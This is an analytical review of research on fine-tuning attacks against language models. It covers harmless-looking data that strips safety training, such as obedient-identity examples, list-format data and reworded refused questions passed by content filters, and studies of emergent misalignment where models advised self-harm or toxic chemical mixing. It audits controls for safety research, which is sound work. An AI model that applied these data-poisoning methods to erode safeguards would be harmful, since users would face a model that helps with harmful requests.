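According to OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning*, the record of a finished job includes the number of epochs, the batch size, the seed and a learning-rate multiplier. The multiplier scales a default rate, so researchers can compare arms within the service but can't easily match them to runs on open models. Customers can also leave the batch size on "auto", according to OpenAI's *Fine Tuning*. If the service picks a size to suit each dataset, the arms may differ in number of steps, so researchers should set the value themselves and check the job record. Thinking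 Machines is more open about the rate itself. Its *Supervised Learning Hyperparameters* gives a formula for estimating the best learning rate for each model, but warns that a full sweep is often slow and expensive.

Checkpoints are a bigger problem because OpenAI saves one at the end of each epoch and keeps only the last three, so a one-epoch run yields just the final model. In Schreiber and Goldstein's DeepSeek run, misalignment began to rise after step 8 of 43, which would not have been visible on a service that saves checkpoints this way.

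The service may also filter the results. A thread on OpenAI's developer forum describes a job that failed during a step called "moderation eval refusals_v3". The name suggests that the service tests whether a model still refuses harmful requests. If it blocks models that do badly, researchers will see only the safer runs of the treated arm and underestimate the content effect. They should therefore report how many jobs failed in each arm.

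Checks inside the network, such as replacing activations or measuring how far the weights moved, require access to the weights. Ciaperoni and colleagues point out that outside auditors who can't submit training jobs depend on the provider even for a placebo model.

It is already too late to add a control to some older studies. OpenAI's *Deprecations* lists 23 October 2026 as the shutdown date for fine-tuned versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4. Organisations that had never used the fine-tuning service lost access to it in May 2026, and remaining customers can't start new jobs from 6 January 2027. If a study of GPT-3.5 Turbo lacks a control, it probably can't be added later, which is a good reason to run controls at the same time as the attack.

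### What shared toolkits standardise

Shared software could make these controls routine. The *SafeTuneBed* toolkit was built because defences against harmful fine-tuning are tested in such varied ways. Of 24 recent defences, more than 60% were tested on a combination of datasets that no other defence used. The toolkit offers seven harmless datasets, each with 0%, 5% or 30% harmful examples mixed in, and keeps the training settings for each dataset the same at all three levels. It scores safety with both a keyword rule and a GPT-4o mini judge, measures general ability, and records every run's settings in code.

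The 0% arm has already revealed a problem that a test with only attacks would have missed. Lisa, a defence that mixes safety training into fine-tuning, preserved safety better than plain LoRA when 30% of the data was harmful. With no harmful data, however, its attack success rate reached 39% on some datasets, compared with at most 25% for plain LoRA.

The standard set has no own-answer arm, no format-only arm and no harmless answers to the harmful prompts. The harmful examples come from a separate dataset, so adding them to mathematics problems or news headlines changes the prompts and the format as well as the content. The rise in harm between the 0% and 30% arms is the combined effect of all three changes.

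The harmless datasets aren't suitable controls for each other either, because under the toolkit's settings a model trains for 50,000 steps on school mathematics and only 457 on Dolly. The experiments also use one starting model and a single learning rate for each dataset.

*TamperBench*, the successor to SafeTuneBed, varies the learning rate, but its search for the worst case can leave the harmful and harmless arms with different learning rates, numbers of steps and chat templates. Attributing safety loss to the content of the training data would require the same chat template and grid of settings in every arm.

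Neither gap would be hard to fill. Adding a dataset to *SafeTuneBed* takes a data file and a few lines of code, so a team that has written a format-only control could share it with the toolkit's other users.

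## Auditing attacks that use harmless-looking data

Several attack studies since 2023 have weakened a model's safety training with data that content filters let through. Each study attributes this to a different feature of the data, such as a promise of obedience, a list format or questions that the model would normally refuse. The strength of the evidence for each explanation depends on what the researchers changed, which arms they trained, what the arms had in common, how often they repeated each run and how they judged the answers.

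### Harmful, obedient and ordinary examples

The 2023 study by Qi and colleagues started this line of research. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama-2-7B-Chat on three kinds of data:

- harmful requests with harmful answers
- ten "identity-shifting" examples, which contain nothing toxic but teach the model to call itself an absolutely obedient agent
- the ordinary instruction datasets Alpaca and Dolly

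GPT-4 graded the answers to 330 harmful requests from 1 to 5. The table gives the share that scored 5 before and after fine-tuning.

| Training data | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Llama-2-7B-Chat |
|---|---|---|
| 10 harmful examples, 5 epochs | 1.8% → 88.8% | 0.3% → 50.0% |
| 100 harmful examples, 5 epochs | 1.8% → 91.8% | 0.3% → 80.0% |
| 10 identity-shifting examples, 10 epochs | 0% → 87.3% | 0% → 68.2% |
| Alpaca, 1 epoch | 5.5% → 31.8% | 0.3% → 16.1% |
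| Dolly, 1 epoch | 4.5% → 23.9% | 0.6% → 12.1% |

Every row proves that fine-tuning on that data can reduce safety. Treating Alpaca as the control for the 100 harmful examples would give a content effect of about 64 points on Llama, but that is a stronger claim than the rows prove.

The harmful run and the Alpaca run differ in more than their data. The harmful run used 100 examples, a batch size of 10 and a learning rate of 0.00005. The Alpaca run used about 50,000 examples, a batch size of 128 and a learning rate of 0.00002. The system prompts also differed, which is why GPT-3.5 Turbo's harmfulness rate before fine-tuning varies between 0% and 5.5%.

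Qi and colleagues found that the harmful-answer rate generally rose when they trained Llama on Alpaca at the higher learning rate and with smaller batches. Smaller batches also mean more steps per epoch, so this test doesn't separate the effect of batch size from that of step count. Training for more epochs did not reliably raise the rate.

However, the amount of training can't explain why the attack with ten harmful examples did three times as much damage to Llama as fine-tuning on Alpaca, because the attack mostly involved less training. It took five steps, while one epoch of Alpaca takes about 390. Steps multiplied by learning rate, the crude measure of dose used earlier, comes to 0.00025 for the attack and 0.0078 for Alpaca, or about 30 times as much.

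A proper control would train on 100 ordinary examples at the attack's settings. A later study, described below, did almost exactly this. It trained the same Llama model with identical settings on either the same 100 harmful examples or 100 random Alpaca examples. The harmful-answer rate was 65.8% with the harmful examples and 13.0% with the Alpaca examples, so most of the damage from the harmful examples depends on their content. The 53-point gap still combines the effects of the harmful answers, the harmful prompts and any difference in format, as earlier sections explained.

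The identity-shifting attack is harder to interpret. In the test, every request came with the obedience prompt and the wording used in training. With the same prompt, the starting model gave no harmful answers, so the prompt alone wasn't enough to produce them. But the fine-tuned model had learned an obedient identity, a fixed opening that agrees to the request, and the habit of answering under that prompt. A control model trained on the same ordinary tasks under the same prompt, but with plain answers, would show how much the identity and the opening added. Without that control, the study can't support a claim about obedience.

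Fine-tuning on ordinary data such as Alpaca and Dolly can reduce safety, but later results from Kim and colleagues and from Fraser and colleagues show that it doesn't have to. The ranking of the two datasets is also unreliable. Qi and colleagues found Alpaca slightly worse than Dolly for Llama, but reported only one figure per condition. A later study found Dolly worse, at 44.8% against 34.6%, with standard deviations of 8 to 9 points across five runs.

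### A hundred selected examples against a hundred random ones

In the later study, *What is in Your Safe Data?*, He, Xia and Henderson (2024) asked whether some harmless examples do more damage than others. They ranked the examples in Alpaca and Dolly by their similarity to a few harmful ones, comparing either the model's internal representations of the examples or their gradients. They then fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on the top 100.

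The table shows the main results for Alpaca and some follow-up experiments on format. Every arm used 100 examples, the same settings and five runs. GPT-3.5 judged the answers to 520 harmful requests.

| Training examples | Harmful-answer rate | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 13.0% | 8.6 |
| Selected by representation | 71.0% | 2.0 |
| Selected by gradient | 66.5% | 5.5 |
| Random requests for lists | 39.4% | 7.0 |
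| Random mathematics questions | 56.3% | 10.0 |
| Random, with answers rewritten as lists | 55.5% | 5.4 |
| Openly harmful | 65.8% | 3.0 |

(*Follow the Gradient*, discussed below, credits the figure above 70% to gradient selection, but it belongs to selection by representation.)

A random subset of the same size is a strong control for selection. It comes from the same dataset, so the same OpenAI model wrote the answers, and it gives the same number of training steps. The five runs of the random arm used five different draws, so its average doesn't depend on a single sample. The gap of 58 points has a standard error of about 4, so chance can't explain it. Neither can fine-tuning itself, the small size of the dataset or anything that all Alpaca examples share.

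The random arm doesn't show which property of the selected examples caused the damage, because any property that correlates with a high score will be more common in the selected set. Here, every top example selected by representation was a list, so the selected set differed from the random one in layout, probably in its opening words, and perhaps in length and subject.

The results also fit poorly with the ranking's premise that examples reduce safety because they resemble harmful data. When He and colleagues ranked Alpaca by gradient similarity to harmful examples alone, the 100 most similar examples produced a rate of 46.6% and the 100 least similar produced 53.1%. On Dolly the order was also reversed, with 4.9% for the most similar and 47.9% for the least. The ranking worked only after they also favoured examples whose gradients pointed away from those of refusals. The highest-ranked and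 lowest-ranked examples then produced rates of 66.5% and 3.8% on Alpaca, and 53.3% and 17.5% on Dolly. Pushing the model away from refusing may therefore matter more than resembling harmful data.

The gap between selected and random examples also varies between models. The same selected Alpaca examples produced a rate 43 points higher than random ones on Llama-2-13B, 31 points higher on Llama-3-8B and 15 points higher on Gemma-7B. Gemma-7B's rate reached 34.2% after fine-tuning on random examples, so a before-and-after comparison would have wrongly attributed much of that damage to the selection.

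### Testing lists and mathematics directly

He et al. noticed lists and mathematics questions among the selected examples and tested both types. Fine-tuning on random list requests or random mathematics questions reduced safety more than fine-tuning on a random sample of Alpaca. The type of example therefore matters, but mathematics questions differ from the rest of Alpaca in both subject and form, so this comparison can't separate the effects of the two.

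The rewriting experiment is better evidence, because it kept the same 100 random examples and changed only the form of the answers, in some cases only by adding "1." at the start. The harmful-answer rate rose from 13.0% to 55.5%, which is more than fourfold, although the paper describes it as doubling. The experiment fills the bottom row of the two-by-two design and keeps the content more nearly constant than Xiao and colleagues' experiment did.

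The artificial lists also did 16 points more damage than the natural ones, so the list format may not fully explain the damage. Natural list requests don't always produce numbered answers (one Alpaca answer names three planets in a sentence), whereas the rewriting may have given most answers the same opening. That would fit the evidence that safety training depends heavily on the first few words of an answer.

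Two features of the test could make the effect of format look larger than it is. First, many of the harmful requests ask for steps or a tutorial, and Xiao and colleagues found the most damage when training and test styles matched. Second, the size of the gap depends on the judge. With a keyword rule, the rate was 94.6% for the examples selected by representation and 18.7% for the random ones, a gap of 76 points instead of 58. The rule counts a numbered list as harmful even if it is useless, because the list contains no apology.

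### Outliers and the length of answers

In *Benign Samples Matter! Fine-tuning On Outlier Benign Samples Severely Breaks Safety*, Guan, Hu and colleagues (2025) selected outliers, meaning examples with unusually large gradients, without comparing them to harmful examples. In their main experiment, they trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 examples per arm, three times each, and GPT-4 graded the answers from 1 to 5.

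| Training data | Alpaca | Dolly |
|---|---|---|
| 100 random examples | 1.13 | 1.21 |
| 100 chosen by He and colleagues' gradient method | 3.52 | 3.40 |
| 100 outliers | 3.47 | 3.71 |

The starting model scored 1.18, and a model trained on openly harmful examples scored 3.55. The gaps between the outliers and the random examples are 2.3 and 2.5 points out of a possible 4, far more than the variation between runs, so the study confirms that the choice of examples matters. Guan and colleagues describe the outliers as three times as harmful as the random examples, but a ratio means little on a scale that starts at 1.

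It is less clear that the selected examples cause harm because they are outliers. Over 90% of the examples selected by the first version of the method had very short answers. Guan and colleagues then trained models on examples of different lengths, chosen at random rather than by outlier score. Training on answers of fewer than four tokens made the model much more harmful and much less likely to refuse, so answer length alone could explain a good deal of what the first version found.

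That length test used only one of the 11 categories of harmful request. Short answers are also hard to judge. For example, one model trained on single-token answers responded to a question about addictive medicines with just the name of a drug. Wang and colleagues, however, saw little harm after training on Dolly's shortest answers, so the effect may depend on the model, the training settings or the judge.

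To correct for length, Guan and colleagues revised the score to reward longer answers. This removes the preference for short answers but may replace it with a preference for long ones. Longer training examples could then raise the harmfulness scores, because a model that has learned to write at length gives more detailed answers, and the judge gives its highest scores only to detailed harmful help. The main comparison uses a random sample that isn't matched to the outliers on length. Drawing 100 random examples with the same length distribution as the outliers would be an easy way to test this.

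The study also tested whether the damage lasts. Models trained first on the outliers and then on 2,000 clinical questions scored between 2.78 and 3.39, depending on the learning rate in the second stage. A model trained only on the clinical questions scored 1.31, but some of that gap may come from having a first stage, whatever the data. Starting with examples selected by He and colleagues' method gave lower scores of 1.62 to 2.13, so the effect depends on which examples come first. A control trained first on random examples would have measured this more directly.

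### Harmless questions that the model refuses

*Safety Offset Learning* (October 2026) proposes a more specific cause. Safety-trained models sometimes refuse harmless questions because the questions sound dangerous. A model fine-tuned on ordinary answers to such questions may learn to stop refusing in general.

The researchers rewrote harmless Alpaca questions so that the model was more likely to refuse them, and kept the original answers. A safety classifier flagged none of the resulting examples. The table gives the average harmfulness of answers to 520 harmful requests after 300 training steps, as graded from 1 to 5 by Gemini 3 Flash.

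| Training data | Llama, 3 billion weights | Llama, 8 billion | Qwen, 4 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Alpaca examples | 1.04 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| He and colleagues' selected 100 | 1.20 | 1.59 | 1.04 |
| Identity-shifting examples | 1.26 | 1.00 | 1.07 |
| Rewritten questions, harmless answers | 2.56 | 2.82 | 2.08 |
| Openly harmful examples | 4.74 | 4.64 | 4.59 |

The two older attacks had very little effect here. This doesn't refute the earlier results, because these models are newer and were trained with LoRA, while He and colleagues had chosen their examples for Llama-2. The test procedure, which was the same for all models, may also have left out the obedience prompt that the identity-shifting attack uses. But the results show that an attack's effect in one setting is a poor predictor of its effect in another.

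This design is the reverse of a matched benign control because it keeps the answers the same and changes the prompts. Rewriting might do damage by itself, so the experiment also included an arm with ordinary paraphrases. On the smaller Llama model after 1,000 steps, the share of harmful requests answered without a refusal phrase was 4% for the original questions, 16% for the paraphrases and 94% for the rewritten questions. Paraphrasing therefore accounts for 12 points of the 90-point increase. But the average harmfulness score for the rewritten questions was only 2.47, so many of the non-refusals gave little harmful help.

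Another experiment varied how strongly the rewritten questions provoked refusals. Four datasets paired the same 100 answers with different rewrites, and the 8-billion-parameter Llama model was trained once on each.

| Questions refused before training | Harmfulness after training |
|---|---|
| 6% | 1.07 |
| 18% | 1.62 |
| 49% | 1.72 |
| 88% | 2.03 |

The original questions gave a score of 1.00. The answers, the number of examples and the amount of training were the same throughout, so only the questions or chance can explain the trend. The results fit the proposed explanation well, but rewriting also made some questions awkward or vague, and the questions refused most often may have been the strangest. Testing rewrites that are just as odd but don't provoke refusals would distinguish the two explanations.

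The same doubt applies to an experiment with alarming words. With four such words added to the end of each question, the model refused 94% of the questions before training, but after training it answered only 5% of harmful requests. With the same words scattered through the question, it refused 91% before training and answered 69% of harmful requests afterward. *Safety Offset Learning* argues that the model can learn to ignore words in a fixed place, whereas scattered words force a more general change. But scattering also garbles the sentence, and the experiment has no control with four neutral words scattered in the same way. Each condition was run only once, which is enough to support the 64-point gap but not the smaller differences.

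The researchers also tried to test the direction of the change by pairing the rewritten questions with refusals. If the proposed explanation is right, this training should preserve safety. The models gave no harmful answers, but they also refused 100% or 66.5% of ordinary requests, depending on the variety of refusals in the training data. With so many refusals, the lack of harmful answers can't establish whether safety survived for the proposed reason. The paper rightly reports this control as unresolved, a conclusion the researchers could not have reached by testing only harmful requests.

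The evidence from inside the network is weaker. The researchers looked at the 5% of weights where the changes from training on the rewritten and original questions differed most. In those weights, the changes from the rewritten questions were more similar to those from one harmful dataset (a cosine of 0.13, against 0.04 for the original questions). But choosing the weights where two arms differ most guarantees that the arms will look different there. Over all the weights examined, the difference in similarity was small (0.14 against 0.11).

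### Removing the suspect examples

If particular examples cause a loss of safety, removing them should prevent some of it. *Follow the Gradient* (October 2026) tested this on Tulu 3, a fine-tuning dataset of 939,343 examples. The researchers removed the 20% whose gradients were most similar to those of unsafe answers, and compared this with three other ways of removing 20%. The table shows the success rate, averaged over three runs, of an attack that adds an optimised string of text to each harmful request.

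| Data removed | Qwen, 1.7 billion weights | Llama, 1 billion | Olmo, 1 billion | Llama, 8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.7% | 38.0% | 48.3% | 11.7% |
| Random | 52.0% | 40.0% | 48.0% | 9.7% |
| Rated least safe by an AI judge | 47.3% | 39.0% | 46.3% | 8.7% |
| Chosen by He and colleagues' method | 46.3% | 35.3% | 49.0% | 9.3% |
| Chosen by the new gradient method | 37.0% | 30.3% | 41.3% | 7.0% |

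The paper's headline reduction of "up to 22%" is relative. It refers to Qwen's drop from 47.7% to 37.0%, which is 10.7 percentage points.

The random arm is the right control for the effect of having less data. Compared with random removal, the gradient method lowered the success rate by 15.0, 9.7, 6.7 and 2.7 points. On the larger Llama model, random removal accounted for 2.0 points of the 4.7-point drop from the full dataset. The gaps for Olmo and the larger Llama model are less certain because they are under three standard errors, with only three runs per arm. The gradient method also gave the lowest success rate on all four models against a second attack, which builds up to the harmful request over several turns of conversation.

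Random removal takes about 20% of every part of Tulu 3, whereas the gradient method removed 7.9% of one set of mathematics problems and around 40% of two sets of safety-related examples. Some of the gradient method's benefit could therefore come from changing the mixture of subjects. A better control would remove the same share of each part as the gradient method did, but choose the examples at random.

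The results also have no row for the models before fine-tuning, so they don't show that fine-tuning on Tulu 3 reduced safety. A dataset can improve a model's safety overall while containing examples that make the improvement smaller. The experiment supports the claim that filtering makes the trained model harder to attack, but not the title's claim that the researchers traced a loss of safety to its source.

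The researchers looked for features that the removed examples had in common and found, for instance, more failed attempts to run code and more arithmetic told as a story. They call these patterns suggestive and propose, as a next step, removing only the examples with one such feature and retraining.

### The audit

| Study | Closest control | Runs per arm | Judge | Most useful missing arm | What the design supports |
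|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qi and colleagues (2023) | Starting model | One figure reported | GPT-4 | Ordinary examples at the attack's settings | Possibility |
| He and colleagues | Random examples; the same examples rewritten as lists | 5 | GPT-3.5, keyword rule | Random examples matched on format and length | Selection matters, and so does list format |
| Guan and colleagues | Random examples | 3 | GPT-4 | Random examples matched on length | Selection matters |
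| *Safety Offset Learning* | Original questions and paraphrases | 1 in the matched and keyword tests | Gemini 3 Flash, keyword rule | Equally odd questions that the model doesn't refuse | The rewritten questions cause the loss |
| *Follow the Gradient* | Random removal | 3 | Trained classifier | Starting model; random removal matched by subset | Filtering by gradient makes models harder to attack |

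The learning-rate controls are also incomplete. Qi and colleagues varied the learning rate for Alpaca but not for the harmful data, and Guan and colleagues varied it for the outliers but not for random examples. The size of the selection effect at other learning rates is therefore mostly unknown, although Wang and colleagues' ranking of Dolly examples held across several learning rates.

The evidence clearly supports the claim that harmless-looking data can remove much of a model's safety training, and a developer who screens only for harmful content will miss such data. It also supports the claim that some harmless-looking examples do more damage than others. Two studies compared such examples with random ones over repeated runs and found large differences in damage, which fine-tuning alone can't explain.

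The evidence for particular features is thinner. List format has the best support, from an experiment that changed little else but used only one model. Refused questions come next. They show a clear trend, but nobody has tested a rival explanation for it. Studies haven't yet separated the effect of outliers from that of answer length, or the effect of an obedient identity from that of the opening words and prompt that came with it. Lists, very short answers and answers to refused questions might all do damage in the same way, by training the model to begin with something other than a refusal. That would explain why the gradient ranking worked only when it took refusals into account, but none of these studies tested this mechanism directly.

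## Auditing the evidence for emergent misalignment

A model that has only lost its refusals does harm when someone asks it to. Research on emergent misalignment reports harm that nobody requested. For example, a model trained to write insecure code may suggest self-harm to a bored user. Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) described the effect in *Training Large Language Models on Narrow Tasks Can Lead to Broad Misalignment*, which first circulated in February 2025 and appeared in *Nature* in January 2026. They trained three comparison models, more than most of the attack studies did.

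### What each arm rules out

Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests, each answered with code that contains a security flaw, without any warning about it. They then asked the model open-ended questions unrelated to code. The table gives approximate rates of misaligned answers to eight selected questions.

| Arm | Training data | Misaligned answers | Explanation it removes |
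|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure code | Ordinary requests, flawed code | About 20% | |
| Secure code | Ordinary requests, sound code | Close to zero | Any training on code does this |
| Teaching | The same flawed code, requested for a class | Close to zero | The code alone does this |
| Jailbroken | Examples from an earlier attack that trains compliance with harmful requests | Close to zero | Any loss of refusals does this |

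The jailbroken arm became important during peer review at *Nature*. One referee argued that the result was unsurprising because earlier work had found a single direction in a model's activations that controls refusal, so a narrow dataset could easily switch off refusals everywhere. In the published *Peer Review File*, Betley and colleagues replied that giving misaligned answers to harmless questions is a different problem from failing to refuse harmful ones, and that the jailbroken models behaved very differently from the insecure-code models.

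The jailbroken data differs from the insecure code in prompts, subject and format, so the gap between those two arms can't be attributed to any one feature. But one model that has lost its refusals and still answers harmless questions decently is enough to show that losing refusals doesn't by itself produce the hostility.

The same referee also wanted a control made of sound code with sinister words such as "exploit" and "payload". Betley and colleagues declined to run it. Their insecure code doesn't contain the word "exploit", and "payload" occurs only five times. The teaching data contains the same code, so if the vocabulary were responsible, the model trained on that data should have become misaligned too.

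The referee did get new controls for a second dataset, in which the model continues lists of numbers with numbers that have bad associations, such as 666. Betley and colleagues trained one model on numbers GPT-4o produced without a system prompt and another on numbers it produced with a benign system prompt similar to the original. Neither model became misaligned, so training on lists of numbers isn't enough to cause the effect.

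### The secure-code arm has different prompts

According to *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, the secure-code data shares less than 5% of its prompts (fewer than 300 of 6,000) with the insecure-code data. The two arms therefore differ in their requests as well as their code. The insecure-code requests might, for example, involve passwords or file permissions more often.

The next table shows which combinations Betley and colleagues trained.

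| | Tasks from the insecure-code data | Tasks from the secure-code data |
|---|---|---|
| Flawed code, no reason given | About 20% | Not trained |
| Flawed code, requested for teaching | Close to zero | Not trained |
| Sound code | Not trained | Close to zero |

The teaching arm largely rules out the tasks as the cause of the misalignment. It uses the same code as the insecure-code arm, so its tasks must be the same too, yet the model stayed aligned. The tasks could still be responsible only if mentioning a class cancelled their effect, which is hard to believe because the tasks themselves are harmless.

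A direct test would fill the bottom left cell with sound answers to the insecure-code requests, which a language model could write quickly. That arm would also help explain why Ministral, alone among the models in EMERGE, shifted substantially after training on secure code. EMERGE's collection includes the teaching data, but its matched comparisons use the secure code.

The teaching arm also narrows the content claim. Training on the same flawed code did almost no damage when the user had asked for it, so insecure code alone can't be the cause. The cause has to involve an ordinary request combined with an answer that quietly harms the user. Betley and colleagues took this as a sign that the apparent intention behind the code matters. The referee thought it equally possible that the mention of teaching is a strong cue of harmlessness that overrides everything else.

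Every training prompt in this arm mentioned a benign purpose and the test questions didn't, so the model may have learned to misbehave only when a prompt mentions teaching. Dubiński and colleagues found misalignment of that kind, which appeared when the test prompt resembled the training data. Testing the teaching model with requests that mention a class would show whether the same thing happened here.

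### Eight questions and forty-eight

The 20% comes from the eight selected questions. Betley and colleagues also preregistered 48 others, fixing the list before testing, and the rate on those was about 6%. Weighting all 56 questions equally gives about 8%.

The lower figure doesn't make the effect spurious. The control arms were given the same questions and stayed close to zero, and the preregistered set was meant to check that the effect didn't depend on the original eight. But selecting questions on which the treated model does badly finds where the gap is widest, much like tuning the learning rate in only one arm. The 6% is a better estimate of how the model behaves on a typical question.

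The gap matters more for the models other than GPT-4o, which the referee noted gave misaligned answers to the preregistered questions about 3% of the time or less. Owain Evans, one of the paper's authors, later wrote in a discussion of Bostock's *Will Any Crap Cause Emergent Misalignment?* (2025) that fine-tuning on benign data can produce 1–2% misalignment on the original tests. If the same holds for the preregistered questions, ordinary fine-tuning could explain one to two thirds of a 3% rate.

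Betley and colleagues replied that the exact size of the effect is not that important because the paper's main contribution is to show that it exists. They added that GPT-4.1 is much worse than GPT-4o, citing Chua and colleagues (2025) for a rate of 48% after training on insecure code. This is a good defence of the claim that the effect can occur, but it is less help in comparing datasets, and later studies have kept using the eight questions for that purpose.

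The eight-question list ranks models fairly well. Across 104 fine-tuned models in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, its scores had a correlation of 0.84 with EMERGE's broader measure, compared with 0.90 for all 56 questions. But it can miss a change completely. Eight open models fine-tuned on insecure code averaged 0.00 on the eight questions, although discrimination shifted by an average of 0.18.

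EMERGE used light fine-tuning, so heavier fine-tuning might have given a different result. But Schreiber and Goldstein also found a consistent effect of insecure code in only 2 of 12 open models. Insecure code, the best-known dataset in this field, is therefore a rather weak cause of emergent misalignment in most open models, and bad advice is a stronger one.

The referees also asked for a check on the judge. Betley and colleagues had tested it on an open model given either an evil or a benevolent system prompt, and it distinguished the two. They had also read answers themselves and broadly agreed with the scores, apart from some failures. These checks show that the judge recognises clear cases, but not that it makes the same mistakes in every arm, which matters when the rates are a few per cent.

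### Bad taste, scatology and swearing

Several small experiments suggest that fine-tuning on odd but harmless data sometimes produces emergent misalignment, so harmful content may not be the only cause.

*Aesthetic Preferences Can Cause Emergent Misalignment* (Woodruff, 2025) reports the largest effect. The training data consists of open-ended questions about taste, with answers expressing a preference for unpopular music, buildings or atmospheres. GPT-4.1 fine-tuned on this data gave misaligned answers 15.9% of the time on the original evaluations. A control trained on popular preferences, expressed in the same contexts and just as strongly, had a notably lower rate. The effect persisted with longer answers or milder preferences, and it also appeared in a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model.

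Bostock used 200 everyday questions with correct but scatological answers, written by Claude. For example, the answer to a question about what a person might find on a pavement is "Dog poo". Bostock fine-tuned GPT-4.1 nano on these for three epochs with a batch size of 1, or 600 steps, and then asked it the eight evaluation questions 200 times each. Harmful answers were rare but clearly more common than before training. One encouraged the user to mix household cleaning products, which can release toxic gas.

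Readers asked for a control, so Bostock had Claude answer the same questions normally and trained a second model on those answers with the same settings. The second model gave fewer harmful answers than the one trained on scatological answers, so the questions, the number of examples and the use of Claude's writing can't explain the whole effect.

Bostock also noticed a problem with this control. The scatological data had a starting loss of about 6 nats per token, while the ordinary answers started at about 3. The model therefore gave the scatological tokens a typical probability of about 0.25% (e⁻⁶) before training, compared with 5% (e⁻³) for the ordinary ones. Both losses ended near 1, so the scatological loss fell by about 5 nats and the ordinary loss by about 2. The scatological model probably had to change more, and that alone might account for some of the harm.

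Gupta and colleagues repeated both experiments on Llama-3.1-8B. The rates were 5.88% of coherent answers for the aesthetic data and 4.52% for the scatological data. They call these rates comparable to the 4.01% that Kaczér and colleagues reported for insecure code. The comparison is loose because the figures come from different studies and small changes in the judge can move such rates by several points.

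These two runs also involved very different amounts of training. The first used 5,000 aesthetic examples for three epochs at a batch size of 16, which took about 940 steps. The second used only 200 examples and took about 38 steps. Gupta and colleagues report no matched control for either run, so it is unknown how much of each rate comes from the oddness of the data and how much from fine-tuning at a fairly high learning rate.

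*Profanity causes emergent misalignment, but with qualitatively different results than insecure code*, a blog post, comes closest to a format experiment. Llama-3.1-8B wrote about topics from Wikipedia, and another model added swear words without changing the facts. Two models then screened the results for anything objectionable besides the swearing, which left about 2,000 examples.

The judge marked down swearing even in harmless answers, and instructions to ignore tone only partly helped. The author therefore read the 75 answers with the worst scores and found that 10 were clearly malicious, two were merely selfish, and the other 63 (84%) were neither. The comparison model gave no malicious answers, but it was an own-answer control, trained on Llama's original text. Comparing against it therefore can't separate the effect of training on swearing from the effect of training on any other unfamiliar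 style.

### What follows if harmless data can do it

These experiments have encouraged an argument that harmful content was never the point. It runs as follows.

1. The odd datasets contain nothing harmful.
2. Training on them produces emergent misalignment.
3. Ordinary fine-tuning doesn't produce it to the same degree.
4. Therefore harmful content isn't necessary.
5. Therefore the rate from odd data is the baseline that harmful data has to beat.

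The answers are harmless, and a separate copy of Claude found no harmful content in Bostock's data, but harmless answers can still reveal a good deal about the person giving them. Qureshi, introducing an interview with Evans, describes a model that began to identify as Adolf Hitler after being trained on 90 innocuous biographical facts, such as a favourite composer. Woodruff's data raises a similar concern because it grew out of preferences expressed by models that were already misaligned, rather than a random sample of odd opinions.

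It is less certain that the result should be called emergent misalignment. Hao and Andrews (2026), in *We need a better way to evaluate emergent misalignment*, fine-tuned a small Qwen model on everyday benign datasets and found apparent misalignment under the usual scoring. When they read the flagged answers, they found that many had drifted into fiction or simply gave poor advice. They concluded that two of the datasets, on finance and fiction, produced "trace amounts" of misalignment on some questions. The swearing experiment had the same scoring problem.

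A reader of Woodruff's post raised a related worry, that the model might have learned to say unpopular things rather than evil ones. The reader proposed asking the model about subjects on which the popular advice is bad, such as the advice to always follow your passion when choosing a career. A contrarian model would reject that advice, while a malicious one would recommend it.

Woodruff's popular-preferences control and Bostock's ordinary-answers control give decent support to the claim that ordinary fine-tuning causes less misalignment. Gupta and colleagues' results give weaker support, because subtracting Evans's 1–2% from their rates leaves roughly 3 to 5 points, and with only eight questions the uncertainty could easily be about 2 points.

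The evidence, mainly Woodruff's, makes it likely that some emergent misalignment can occur without harmful content in the training data. Harmful content may still have an effect when it is present, because the results from training models on scatology don't change the difference between the insecure-code and teaching arms.

The step to a new baseline is the weakest. Gupta and colleagues describe their rates as a benign baseline against which to compare the effects of targeted data. This is right if odd data is like a placebo that imitates only the unfamiliarity of harmful data. But odd data may be more like a placebo that contains a small amount of the drug. The placebo in the oseltamivir trials may have had a similar fault, because its bitter ingredient can also upset the stomach and may have masked part of the drug's side effect.

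Suppose that a model gives misaligned answers 20% of the time after fine-tuning on harmful data, 6% after odd data and 1% after ordinary data. The effect of harmful data is then 14 points measured against odd data and 19 points measured against ordinary data. If odd data adds its 5 points by suggesting a bad character, and harmful data works the same way, then subtracting the 6% removes part of the effect being studied. Odd data is a useful additional control, but it shouldn't replace ordinary data.

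### Three explanations

The dispute therefore depends on why odd data does damage, and there are three main explanations.

The persona account holds that a language model has learned to write as many kinds of character, and that fine-tuning changes which of them it tends to write as. In the discussion of Bostock's post, one reader compared this to updating a probability. If wᵢ is the weight on character i, then after training

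new wᵢ ∝ wᵢ × (probability that character i would give the training answers)

Suppose a model starts with a weight of 0.1% on a malicious prankster and the rest on a helpful assistant, and the prankster is five times as likely to give each odd answer. Four such answers multiply the prankster's odds by 5⁴ = 625, which raises its weight to about 38%. This calculation shows how harmless answers could shift a model towards harm. Real training is much less regular, since 200 examples don't always produce a prankster.

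It also explains the teaching arm, in which the user asks for flawed code for a class. A helpful assistant is about as likely to supply that code as a malicious one, so the weights hardly change. *Emergent misalignment as contextual role inference* makes a similar point about an Anthropic experiment, in which telling a model that its training data was bad could stop the misbehaviour from spreading. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* supplies evidence from inside the network. The features that most strongly steered the misbehaviour included one for a toxic persona and several for sarcasm.

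On the unfamiliar-data account, the meaning of the training answers matters less than how unlikely the model was to produce them before fine-tuning. Models may store "normal" and "aligned" behaviour in overlapping ways, so training that moves a model far from one also moves it away from the other. This account fits several of the results. Before fine-tuning, a model is probably less likely to express unpopular tastes than popular ones, and less likely to write unannounced security flaws than sound code. The teaching arm also fits, because a request for flawed code makes flawed code a more likely answer.

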